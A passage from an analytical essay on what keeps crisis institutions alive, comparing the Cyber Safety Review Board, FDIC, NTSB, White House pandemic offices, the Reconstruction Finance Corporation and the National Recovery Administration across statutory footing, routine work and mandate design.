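When Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies. That day, DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, and the board never finished its investigation. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, wrote in a memo that the department was committed to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses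 members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

DHS was able to end the board's work in a day, as the argument from statutory footing predicts, but it did so using only its power over the board's members. Greene points out that the administration left Biden's order in force while repealing other orders on cybersecurity, and he took this as a sign that the board might return.

#### The statute it never got

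DHS had sought legislation for the board well before the dismissals. In April 2023 Robert Silvers, a DHS undersecretary, said the department was working with Congress and the White House on a bill to authorise the board's funding and give it subpoena power (The Record, *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*). A Senate committee held a hearing on the board in January 2024, but Congress did not pass a bill.

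The department's draft is CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023). CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of DHS through which the board reported. The draft would have required the secretary to establish the board and assign it permanent staff. The board could have opened a review on its own initiative by a two-thirds vote, and its federal members could have approved subpoenas by the same margin.

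This would probably not have protected the board's members from dismissal in 2025. The secretary would still have appointed all of them, up to twenty, and the draft does not limit their dismissal. Under American law, the power to appoint generally includes the power to remove, unless a statute provides otherwise. Huffman could therefore have sent much the same memo. Afterwards, though, a secretary who left the board empty would have been neglecting a duty set by Congress, and the permanent staff might have stayed on. The White House pandemic office, however, stood empty for about a year despite a similar duty.

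Even without a statute, the board had allies on the relevant committees. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* reports that in May 2025 four senators from the intelligence and homeland security committees urged DHS to restore the board, complaining that the department had already had more than four months to do so. All four were Democrats, in the minority in the Senate, so they could do less for the board than members of the majority could. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked DHS earlier that year to review the board's structure before reviving it, because he saw no safeguard against members' conflicts of interest.

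#### Its status in late 2026

The board was still empty in November 2026, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. DHS had announced no new members in the 22 months since the dismissals. It is unclear whether the board still existed in law. If its two-year terms ran from its charter, the secretary had to extend it in September 2025. Hanson calls it vacant, while Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, calls it disbanded, and neither mentions an extension. The board was certainly hollowed out, but it may not count as terminated under the strict rule, which counts only legal endings.

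Both were writing after a week in which Microsoft's email service, the air traffic control network, online banking and a classified National Security Agency network had outages. Officials attributed none of these to hackers. Each organisation explained its own failure, and no federal agency published an account covering all of them. The board might not have done so either. Hanson notes that it had never reviewed an accidental outage, and that only the president, the secretary of homeland security or the director of CISA could assign it a case.

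Two bills before Congress would create a statutory successor. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent board with subpoena power. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. In November Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced a bill in the House for a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. It would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Both bills were in committee when Hanson wrote, and they lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

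### What a statute leaves open

The dismissals of January 2025 also allow a rough comparison between bodies with and without a statute. DHS emptied other committees the same day, including one on aviation security formed after the 1988 Pan Am bombing (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025). Congress had written that committee into law, but its members lost their seats along with those of the cyber board.

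Bodies with more formal independence fared little better. In the same week, the White House asked all three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a body Congress founded by statute, to resign, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In April 2026 Trump dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which helps govern the National Science Foundation and has existed by statute since 1950 (University of Washington, *Entire National Science Board Dismissed*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that members learned of it in a message from the Presidential Personnel Office.

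Congress also decides funding separately from authorisation, and most agencies depend on a new appropriation each year. Silvers asked Congress for both a law and funding for the cyber board, Federal News Network reported in 2023. Congress had already shown why both were necessary when it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment without abolishing it.

A statute also cannot ensure that an agency has a leader. CISA has had a statutory basis since 2018, and both the 2023 draft and the Luttrell bill would place their boards in the same department as CISA. According to Rosenzweig, CISA had been without a leader since January 2025, and in November 2026 the president's latest nominee faced Senate opposition that looked likely to defeat the nomination.

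A statute preserves the chance to revive an institution. The White House pandemic office got a director in July 2026 without a new law because Congress had never repealed the one that created it. A later administration could refill the cyber board just as easily, but only if every president and secretary in the meantime had kept it.

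## Routine work between crises

A crisis body with tasks that recur every week can justify its budget every year and keep its staff in practice. Without such tasks, it looks idle between crises and its budget is easy to cut. When the last employee left the White House pandemic office in mid-2025, no service to the public stopped. If the FDIC's staff all left, banks would miss examinations within days, and nobody would be ready to take over the next bank to fail.

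Routine work may help an institution survive without making it useful. A pandemic office might save more lives with one good plan than with ten years of weekly reports, and a lending agency might spend decades making loans that private banks would have made anyway. For an institution to last, its work also has to continue after the crisis, and the work of the New Deal relief bodies did not.

### The FDIC's ordinary week

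Most of the FDIC's work concerns banks that are still open. The FDIC's *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998) explains that the law generally requires an examination of each bank every 12 to 18 months. The agency supervised 2,738 banks at the end of 2025, according to its *Statistics At A Glance*, so this schedule would mean starting between 35 and 53 examinations in an average week, though state regulators share the work. Examiners look for too little capital, bad loans, excessive lending to insiders, poor records and incompetent managers. They also check whether banks obey consumer protection laws.

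Every quarter the FDIC collects a risk-based premium, called an assessment, from the banks it insures. A bank's latest examination rating helps determine its premium, so the FDIC could not price its insurance properly if examinations stopped. FDIC staff also manage what is left of banks that failed in earlier years, sometimes by selling loans or suing the people responsible for a failure.

### How the FDIC closes a bank

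A closure begins when the state or federal regulator that chartered a bank tells the FDIC that the bank may fail. If the bank is running out of capital, the FDIC usually has time to prepare. Once the bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to close it. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes what happens in those weeks.

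FDIC staff visit the failing bank, collect records of its deposits, loans, contracts and computer systems, and explain the process to its directors. Outside specialists value a sample of the assets. The FDIC then invites healthy banks to bid in confidence, after checking with their regulators that they are fit to buy. Bidders sign a confidentiality agreement and study the failing bank's books in a secure online archive. If the bank finds new capital or a private buyer in the meantime, the FDIC calls off the sale.

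Bids for a failing bank are sealed and ideally due one or two weeks before the closing date. The FDIC compares each bid with the cost of paying the insured depositors itself and liquidating the bank. Suppose a bank owes $100 million, all of it to insured depositors, and its assets would bring in $85 million after expenses. Liquidation would cost the insurance fund $15 million. If a bidder offers to take all the deposits and assets in return for $10 million from the fund, accepting the bid saves the fund $5 million. The law requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs the fund least, with an exception for failures that threaten the whole financial system.

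The winning bidder signs the documents before the bank closes. On the closing date, the chartering authority revokes the charter, shuts the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver, which makes it the legal manager of the bank's remaining affairs. The whole bank passes into the receivership, and the FDIC immediately transfers to the buyer whatever it agreed to take. FDIC staff take custody of the premises and records, post public notices, bring the accounts up to date and divide them between the buyer and the receivership.

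If no bid costs less than liquidation, the FDIC pays the insured depositors directly. According to *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, the FDIC's account of its work in the 2008–2013 crisis, it almost always mails most of them checks by the Monday or Tuesday after a Friday failure. The first such payment took longer. It was a check for $1,250 to Lydia Lobsiger, dated July 3, 1934, after Fondulac State Bank in East Peoria, Illinois, closed in May.

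Creditors then file their claims. The FDIC pays the receivership's expenses and any secured claims first, then depositors, and it collects the share of those it has already paid. General creditors receive money only if depositors have been repaid in full, and shareholders come last. The receivership ends when the FDIC has disposed of all the assets and dealt with all the claims, which can take years.

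The closure of Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust in Chicago on January 30, 2026, was fairly typical. WREnews' *Chicago Bank Becomes First to Fail in 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois regulators closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. First Independence Bank of Detroit took over nearly all the deposits, agreed to buy about $251 million of assets, and reopened the bank's only office as its own branch. Customers could keep using their checks and cards, and the FDIC estimated the cost to its fund at $19.7 million, according to American Banker (2026).

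### The quiet decades

Few years have brought the FDIC many closures. In 58 of the 92 years from 1934 to 2025, fewer than ten insured banks failed.

| Period | Insured banks that failed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 9 | 9 |
| 1935–1942 | 381 | 48 |
| 1943–1974 | 116 | 4 |
| 1975–1981 | 73 | 10 |
| 1982–1994 | 1,597 | 123 |
| 1995–2007 | 58 | 4 |
| 2008–2013 | 489 | 82 |
| 2014–2022 | 47 | 5 |
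| 2023–August 2026 | 14 | 4 |

The figures up to 1994 and for 2008–2013 come from the FDIC's two histories. The rest, except for 2026, come from *Failures of all Institutions for the United States and Other Areas*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The early figures leave out savings and loan associations, which makes a large difference in some years. For 1989, FRED lists 530 failures and the FDIC's table lists 207. In August 2026, American Banker reported that Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank had become the year's fifth failure, the most since 2023. A month earlier, its article *Kansas bank becomes second in a week to fail, fourth this year* (2026) had noted that failures had become exceedingly rare.

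The FDIC continued to do substantial work in the quiet years. In 1968, when three insured banks failed, it spent $29 million on administration and operations, while its insurance losses and expenses came to about $0.1 million. A body whose only job was to pay depositors would have had almost nothing to do that year, or in most years between 1943 and 1974.

The Second World War put the FDIC under more pressure than the peacetime lulls did. Only 28 insured banks failed from 1942 to 1945, and the government had more urgent uses for people and office space. The FDIC lost examiners to the military and to defense programs, and it moved some of its headquarters staff to Chicago. It could not examine all its banks every year again until 1951. But the government also needed someone to supervise about 4,000 federal credit unions, and it chose the FDIC because the agency already had examiners. The FDIC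 supervised the credit unions for six years without insuring their deposits.

In 1962 the FDIC paid out nothing for failed banks, the only such year in its history up to 1998. At the dedication of its new headquarters in 1963, Wright Patman, who chaired the House Banking and Currency Committee, complained, "I think we should have more bank failures." He thought the FDIC and its fellow regulators did their routine work so strictly that banks had become too safe. Despite the lack of failures, he did not call the agency idle.

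The FDIC's survival through the quiet decades is consistent with the claim that routine work protects an institution, but does not prove it. The FDIC was also funded by its own assessments on banks, so Congress could not have defunded it through the annual budget even if it had seemed idle.

### The NTSB's caseload

Unlike the FDIC, the NTSB collects no premiums and needs money from Congress every year, so it is a better test of whether routine work helps an institution last. In March 2026 it was investigating nearly 1,250 cases, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). That is roughly three open cases per employee, including employees who do not investigate accidents. The NTSB has averaged about 2,600 aviation cases a year since 1967, or 50 a week. Most involve small private aircraft, and few make national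 news.

Because the NTSB regularly investigates small accidents, it does not have to assemble a team from nothing when a disaster happens. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Later that year a UPS cargo plane crashed in Kentucky and killed 15. The NTSB investigated both, and it was already examining wreckage and interviewing witnesses every week. The small cases also mean that Congress could not close the NTSB without deciding who should investigate the next crash.

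Air crashes guaranteed that some federal body would investigate them, but the government could move that work from one body to another. The short-lived Air Safety Board had a steady supply of accidents to investigate, and when Roosevelt ended it, other bodies took over the work.

### Pandemic offices that wait

The White House has twice set up a pandemic unit after an epidemic and then failed to maintain it. The first, a directorate for global health security at the National Security Council, was created after the 2014 Ebola outbreak. President Trump disbanded it in 2018 and drew heavy criticism when Covid-19 arrived, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. The Obama administration had also left a written guide to handling outbreaks. Trump's officials were briefed on it in his first year but then set it aside and forgot about it, according to a Politico report cited in SEJ's *White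 House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). The directorate had no statute, so its end is equally good evidence that founding an institution by law matters.

The later pandemic office, the OPPR, is a better test of the two explanations because it has a statute but little routine work. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* section makes its director the president's principal adviser on pandemics and has the director help coordinate federal agencies. NOTUS reported that much of the office's work under Biden went into a new guide to outbreaks. All of this could be valuable, but it mainly served the president. The office issued no permits and inspected no laboratories, so nobody outside the government would have lost a scheduled service when its staff left.

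Sara Brenner, who has led the office since July 2026, is on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services. SEJ's summary counts two staff members, perhaps because it includes Rachel Idowu, a specialist who works at the National Security Council, according to NOTUS.

Bird flu was spreading when the office emptied in 2025, and one of the administration's main aims in responding to it was to lower egg prices. A record measles outbreak and a large Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo followed. When the administration did appoint Brenner, a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that she would help with "multiple ongoing outbreaks". The simplest version of the argument, that politicians cut a standby body because nothing is happening, therefore does not fit this case well. The office had plenty to do, but no task that had to be finished in any given week regardless of the president's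 priorities.

The loss of staff may also have delayed other work. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90 to 180 days. A year later, the White House science office had not issued them. A former official told NOTUS that people working on the subject at the science office and the National Security Council kept leaving. This explanation comes from one anonymous critic, but it fits the idea that expertise disappears when nobody is steadily employed to use it.

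These are only two cases, and the same president was responsible for both. His administration may have been hostile to pandemic planning in particular, and a different president might have kept both units. The FDIC and the NTSB, by contrast, have lasted through presidents of both parties.

### The Reconstruction Finance Corporation

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) is a better challenge to the claim, because it was born in a crisis, found plenty of routine work and closed anyway. Congress founded it in January 1932 to lend to struggling banks, after the bankers' own National Credit Corporation had failed to do enough. Butkiewicz, an economist at the University of Delaware, tells its history in an encyclopedia entry. The founding law allowed the RFC ten years at most. It needed the president's approval to operate beyond the first year and a vote in Congress to lend beyond the second.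 Congress kept extending its life and adding to its duties.

The RFC did not stop the panic of early 1933, but it helped rebuild the banks afterwards by buying stock and other securities from almost 6,800 of them, mostly by the end of 1935. It also lent to farmers, exporters, homeowners and disaster victims. Roosevelt found it convenient because it could borrow from the Treasury outside the normal budget.

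Even so, Roosevelt twice told Jesse Jones, the head of the RFC, to stop lending because Roosevelt meant to close the agency. The first time was in October 1937, but he changed his mind within months because of a recession. The second was in early 1940, before Germany invaded France and the Low Countries. During the war, the RFC paid for synthetic rubber, a tin smelter and other military supplies. Of the $33.3 billion it disbursed in its lifetime, $20.9 billion went to its wartime subsidiaries. Up to 1945, then, new emergencies did at least as much as routine work to keep it open.

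After the war the RFC faced no emergency of that size, and its main work was business loans and mortgages. This work was routine, since firms want loans every week, and it kept the corporation going for about eight years. But each loan also favoured a particular borrower, and congressional investigators began to ask who was getting loans and why. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Study of Reconstruction Finance Corporation* appeared in February 1951 under the heading "Favoritism and Influence". According to the magazine Financial History (2022), the hearings led to a consensus that small businesses needed the loans, but that the RFC had grown too big and was tinged with corruption.

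In July 1953 Congress passed a law to end the RFC's lending and created the Small Business Administration to continue the loans to small firms. The RFC made its last loans that September and spent nearly four years collecting debts and selling assets. A reorganization plan abolished it on June 30, 1957 (Treasury Department, 1957). Its remaining functions went to the Housing and Home Finance Agency, the General Services Administration, the Small Business Administration and the secretary of commerce (U.S. Code, 2005, note).

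The scandal may not have caused the RFC's closure. Butkiewicz does not mention it and begins his account of the closure with President Eisenhower's inauguration in January 1953. The timing also suggests that the change of government mattered, because the RFC outlived the Senate report by two years and lost its lending powers only after Republicans had taken the presidency and both houses of Congress. In Lewis's data, agencies were at greater risk under those conditions. The scandal probably gave the new government a reason to close the RFC that few people would dispute.

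The example of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) suggests that routine work is not enough to save an organisation. The RFC's work outlasted it, since the Small Business Administration still lends to small firms. Similarly, in 1989 Congress abolished the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation and gave the insurance of savings associations to the FDIC. Steady demand makes a service hard to stop, but a legislature that dislikes the provider can give the work to another organisation.

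The kind of routine work may matter as well. RFC officials chose which businesses got money, which gave people a reason to seek influence over them. The FDIC has less room for favours, because a formula governs premiums, the law limits what each depositor can recover and, since 1991, the FDIC must normally accept the bid for a failed bank that costs the insurance fund least. It has still had some discretion. From 1971 it used a power to lend to failing banks that it judged essential to their communities, beginning with a small bank that served Black neighbourhoods in Boston.

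### Does routine work crowd out readiness?

A body can survive on its everyday work and still be unready for the kind of disaster that led to its founding. One danger is that its routine becomes outdated. In 1936 FDIC examiners most often complained of thin capital, insider lending, bad loans, poor records and weak management. In a survey 40 years later they named the same problems and two others, even though banking had become much riskier by then. Edward Roddy, who directed bank supervision from 1971 to 1975, led the first substantive changes to examination policy in several decades. Until then, examiners were supposed to give every bank a full examination each year, however small and sound it was. Afterward they spent more of their time on the banks most likely to cost the fund money. The old policy had misdirected their effort, although nobody has shown that it made the failures of the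 1980s worse.

Skills also fade when routine work doesn't use them. Examining a healthy bank is different work from selling a failed one, and the FDIC had little practice at selling failed banks after the mid-1990s. By 1998, when it was planning for computer failures in 2000, many of its specialists in failed banks had moved to other jobs, and it had to search its staff for people with experience.

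The FDIC kept cutting its staff between 1994 and 2008. It knew it might be short of people if many banks failed at once, but thought this unlikely. It also remembered that shedding the permanent employees hired for the previous crisis had been slow and demoralising. No insured bank failed between mid-2004 and February 2007. The agency as a whole was secure and busy, but the part of it kept for crises shrank much as a separate standby office might have.

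The FDIC prepared for a crisis in these years. From 1999 it ran exercises on the failure of a large bank and wrote new rules to fix the problems they exposed. It trained employees in several kinds of work so it could move them to failed banks when necessary, and in 2005 it arranged to rehire retirees more easily in a crisis. The events of late 2008 were still worse and faster than it had planned for. IndyMac, a California savings institution, failed suddenly in July and cost the fund $12.4 billion, more than any earlier failure. Washington Mutual, with $307 billion in assets, failed in September and was the largest bank the agency had ever handled. Bank failures rose from 25 that year to 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010.

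The FDIC closed all of these banks, along with another 167 by the end of 2013. When buyers became scarce, it revived a type of contract from the previous crisis, under which it shared future losses on a failed bank's loans with the buyer. Its everyday work had not prepared it for the scale of the crisis, but it had a working procedure for closing banks and a trained workforce it could draw extra people from. The White House pandemic office had no staff to redeploy when it reopened in 2026, and its director was on loan from another department.

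## A clear and limited mandate

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation had wide and growing duties, which suggests that the kind of job a law gives a body may matter as much to whether it lasts as the amount of work it has. A mandate is clear if an outsider can tell whether the body has done its job. It is limited if the body leaves rule-making, punishment and blame to others.

A mandate can be clear without being limited, and vice versa. The FDIC's mandate is clear, because anyone can check whether the depositors of a failed bank got their money, but it is hardly limited, since the FDIC also writes rules for banks and can penalise those that break them. The White House pandemic office has a limited mandate, because it advises and coordinates but cannot give orders. That mandate isn't clear, since nobody can say how well the office has prepared the country until the next pandemic.

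The NTSB's mandate is unusually clear and fairly limited. The board's chairwoman told a congressional committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that it covers every civil aviation accident in the United States. In other kinds of transport, it covers accidents that the law defines, along with some that the board judges catastrophic or part of a recurring problem.

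An outsider can check this work case by case, and Congress has made the checking easier. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* has an appendix of about twenty pages on accident investigations the agency did not complete, most of them on the railways. A clear mandate can therefore embarrass an agency as well as protect it. A clear task also doesn't make the results easy to measure. Homendy writes in the same report that the NTSB measures success by what does not happen, which makes its full effect hard to quantify.

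The one exception to the mandate's limits is that the NTSB hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and mariners whose licences a regulator has suspended or revoked. It received 284 such appeals in 2025. It can overturn a penalty, but it does not start the cases.

### How the NTSB investigates

After a major accident the NTSB sends a team to the site, often within hours. Hall described the procedure in *National Transportation Safety Board* in the late 1990s, when he chaired the board. A team may have experts in up to 14 specialties, including engines, weather, air traffic control and human performance. Each NTSB expert leads a group of people from industry and government who collect the facts on one subject.

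The NTSB calls the organisations that supply these people "parties". Parties typically include the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control. The NTSB admits organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and that can offer technical expertise. It does not let them send lawyers or insurers. The parties' experts work under NTSB direction and may propose findings at the end, but they take no part in the NTSB's analysis or its decision on the cause.

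The NTSB needs this help because it is too small to employ a specialist in every aircraft and locomotive. The parties benefit too, since a manufacturer that takes part can learn of a defect early and fix it. The danger is that a manufacturer will steer investigators away from its own mistakes. The NTSB reduces that danger by putting one of its employees in charge of each group and by keeping a public docket, an online file of factual reports, interview transcripts, photographs and data. It usually opens the docket before it announces a cause, so outsiders can compare the evidence with the conclusion. The law forbids the release of cockpit voice recordings, but the NTSB publishes a transcript of the relevant parts.

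In major cases the board members then meet in public and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. They leave the other cases to the staff, who issued 1,418 of the 1,436 reports in 2025.

Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban only to the report that contains the board's analysis and probable cause. Lawyers may still use the investigators' factual reports, and NTSB employees may testify about facts they observed. A manufacturer can therefore cooperate without fearing that the board's conclusions will decide a lawsuit, although the facts it helped to collect may still be used against it.

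Any recipient may refuse an NTSB recommendation. Airlines and manufacturers don't have to reply, but the secretary of transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must do so in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation and give reasons for any refusal. The U.S. Code's *Title 49 Transportation* also requires the NTSB to send Congress a yearly list of the recommendations to the secretary that it has closed as unacceptable, with both sides' explanations.

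### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita was approaching Reagan National Airport when the controller asked its crew to switch to another runway. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on a route that passed close to the new approach path. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, up to 12 aircraft at a time.

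About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but they did not hear that it was circling to the other runway because radio reception was poor. The instructor on board reported having the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button at that moment and blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided about 280 feet above sea level, and nobody on board either one survived.

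In March 2025, before issuing its final report, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever airplanes were using that runway, and to find another route for helicopters. The transportation secretary acted on this immediately, according to the NTSB's annual report. The board held a three-day hearing that summer and voted on the probable cause on January 27, 2026.

The finding, on the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* page, first cites the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review its routes regularly, and failed to act on earlier recommendations. It also cites the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, and failures by the helicopter crew, the control tower and the Army. The NTSB's mandate keeps it from deciding legal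 liability but leaves it free to criticise, even a federal agency whose cooperation it needs. The NTSB addressed 33 of its 50 new recommendations to the FAA.

One of them concerned ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. The FAA does not require it, though aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The jet's pilots did not have ADS-B In, and the Army crew had left their ADS-B Out switched off, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). In the NTSB's modelling, an alert based on ADS-B could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. That figure comes from UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), which summarises a trade publication's report.

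The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008 (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026). The FAA used to say that aircraft did not need it, but after the collision the agency said that it "supports ADS-B In and technologies like it", according to FlightGlobal. By then Congress had taken up the issue. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, but the bill fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support. House Republicans had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which the NTSB refused to endorse and which exempted more aircraft. The House passed a version in April 2026, and the two chambers then had to reconcile their bills (AVweb, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

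In July, six months after the board's vote, Homendy complained that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps (WTOP, *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress*, 2026). On November 17 the lead senators announced a deal on civilian aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation. The Senate's bill would give operators until the end of 2031, which is 23 years after the NTSB began asking.

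Stubbornness explains only part of the delay. Todd Inman, a board member until President Trump dismissed him in March 2026, thought ADS-B In might have prevented the collision. But in a statement published with the NTSB's report, he called it an emerging technology that many older regional jets could not yet use, and he considered FAA reform more urgent.

### How often recipients comply

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967 and closed over 13,000. According to its latest annual report, recipients carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of the closed cases. Hall gave almost the same figure in the 1990s.

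That rate depends on what the NTSB counts. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines three kinds of acceptable closure: the recipient has done what the board asked, met the same aim in another way, or gone further than the board wanted. A promise to act does not count, because the recommendation stays open until the work is finished. A refused recommendation also stays open, and so does not count as a failure, while the board still hopes to change the recipient's mind. The 82 percent therefore excludes the 197 recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies that were open at the end of 2025 with a response the NTSB considered unacceptable.

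*Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) avoided this problem by following all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. Their status at the end of January 2025 was as follows.

| Status | Number | Share of all 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, action acceptable | 80 | 43% |
| Closed, action unacceptable | 29 | 16% |
| Closed for other reasons | 9 | 5% |
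| Open, response acceptable | 55 | 29% |
| Open, response unacceptable | 14 | 7% |

Recipients had carried out 68 percent of the closed recommendations, but only 43 percent of all those issued. If every recipient with an acceptable plan completes it, the second figure will rise to 72 percent. The closed recommendations had taken an average of 3.8 years. All the recommendations concerned aviation, and most went to the FAA, so the rate may be higher elsewhere.

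In its yearly figures, the NTSB counts a closed recommendation once for each recipient, so a single recommendation to all fifty states could produce fifty acceptable closures. The NTSB's two published counts for 2025 also differ. The annual report lists 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, while the *Safety Recommendations* page lists 67 and 9. About nine in ten closures were acceptable on either count.

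The board members decide whether a response is acceptable, and the NTSB could raise its acceptance rate by recommending easier changes. There is no sign that it does, and its long campaign for ADS-B In suggests that it doesn't. The rate also doesn't count changes that companies make during an investigation, before any recommendation. The NTSB recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025, but its definition includes some that companies took independently of an investigation.

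### Fewer enemies and slower changes

An industry has more reason to fight a regulator than an adviser. A regulator's rule imposes costs on every firm it covers, and a firm that breaks it may be fined. A firm that dislikes an NTSB recommendation can ignore it or try to persuade the regulator to ignore it, so it would gain little from closing the NTSB. In the dispute over ADS-B In, the pressure fell on Congress and the FAA, which could impose the cost.

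A body whose findings bind nobody is also hard to sue. In 2015 the father of a pilot killed in a plane crash challenged the NTSB's findings, but a federal appeals court refused to review them. The court reasoned that the reports have no legal consequences, partly because the law bars their use in damages suits.

But limiting a body's powers has not been enough to ensure that it survives. The Air Safety Board, the Cyber Safety Review Board and the Office of Technology Assessment had no power to regulate anyone, yet politicians closed the first, dismissed the members of the second and defunded the third. Such limits are not necessary either, since the FDIC and the Securities and Exchange Commission have lasted since the 1930s with powers to make rules and punish. A limited mandate probably removes one threat to a body's survival, but nobody has measured how much that helps.

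Because the NTSB can recommend changes but not require them, known dangers can persist for years. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examines the board's aviation recommendations since 2000. In 2016, after a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on all charter and air taxi flights. The FAA had still not done so by the time of the paper, and at least 19 people had died in later accidents that led the NTSB to repeat its concerns. One was the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. Recorders do not prevent crashes by themselves, so requiring them would not necessarily have saved these people.

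Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that his agency had to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs, while the NTSB could recommend whatever it saw fit. The FAA can move quickly when it agrees. In 2018 the NTSB asked it to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not release quickly, and the FAA did so three days later, Roggow notes.

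Giving the NTSB power over the rules would remove some of the delay, but it would also make the board responsible for them. The board would have to weigh costs as the FAA does, and after a crash it might have to investigate its own decisions. It would have been much harder for the board to reach its finding on the Washington collision if it had approved the helicopter route itself.

### The National Recovery Administration

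Roosevelt reluctantly signed the Banking Act on June 16, 1933. The same day, he signed the National Industrial Recovery Act, from which he expected much more. He predicted that history would call it perhaps the most important law Congress had ever passed. The National Recovery Administration (NRA), which he set up to carry out the main part of the law, was finished within two years.

The NRA's job was to bring the economy out of the Depression by having whole industries agree on codes of fair competition. Trade associations drafted the codes, which set minimum wages and maximum working hours and often restricted prices or output. Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it, and a violation was a crime. The NRA produced more than 500 codes.

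This mandate was neither clear nor limited. An outsider could count the codes but could not tell whether they were helping the recovery, which economists still debate. The codes also gave many people a reason to object, because they fixed wages and prices for much of American business. Small firms complained that large competitors had written the codes to suit themselves, and unions complained that employers ignored the labour provisions.

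Enforcement led to the NRA's end. The government prosecuted the Schechter brothers, kosher poultry dealers in Brooklyn, for breaking the code for their trade. The charges included selling an unfit chicken and letting customers choose individual birds. The brothers appealed, and on May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for them in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. It held that Congress had given the president power to make law without setting adequate standards for using it, and that the code regulated local business that was beyond Congress's power to regulate. The Court therefore struck down the NRA's codes partly because the agency's mandate lacked limits.

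The court's decision only partly explains why the NRA ended. The code provisions were due to expire that June anyway, and Roosevelt was asking Congress to renew them for two more years. Congress could have tried again with a narrower law. Instead it gave the NRA only a short extension without its powers over industry, and Roosevelt closed it at the end of 1935. By then the NRA had lost much of its support. Congress did try again for farming. In January 1936 the court struck down the central scheme of the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, which paid farmers to grow less, and within weeks Congress passed a substitute that kept the agency running. Some of the NRA's work also returned in narrower laws, on collective bargaining in 1935 and on wages and hours in 1938.

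The NRA and the FDIC began under the same president and Congress, and both rested on statutes, so the difference in their mandates is a plausible reason why the FDIC lasted and the NRA did not. But the FDIC also had its own income and a simpler task, and two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

### Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch

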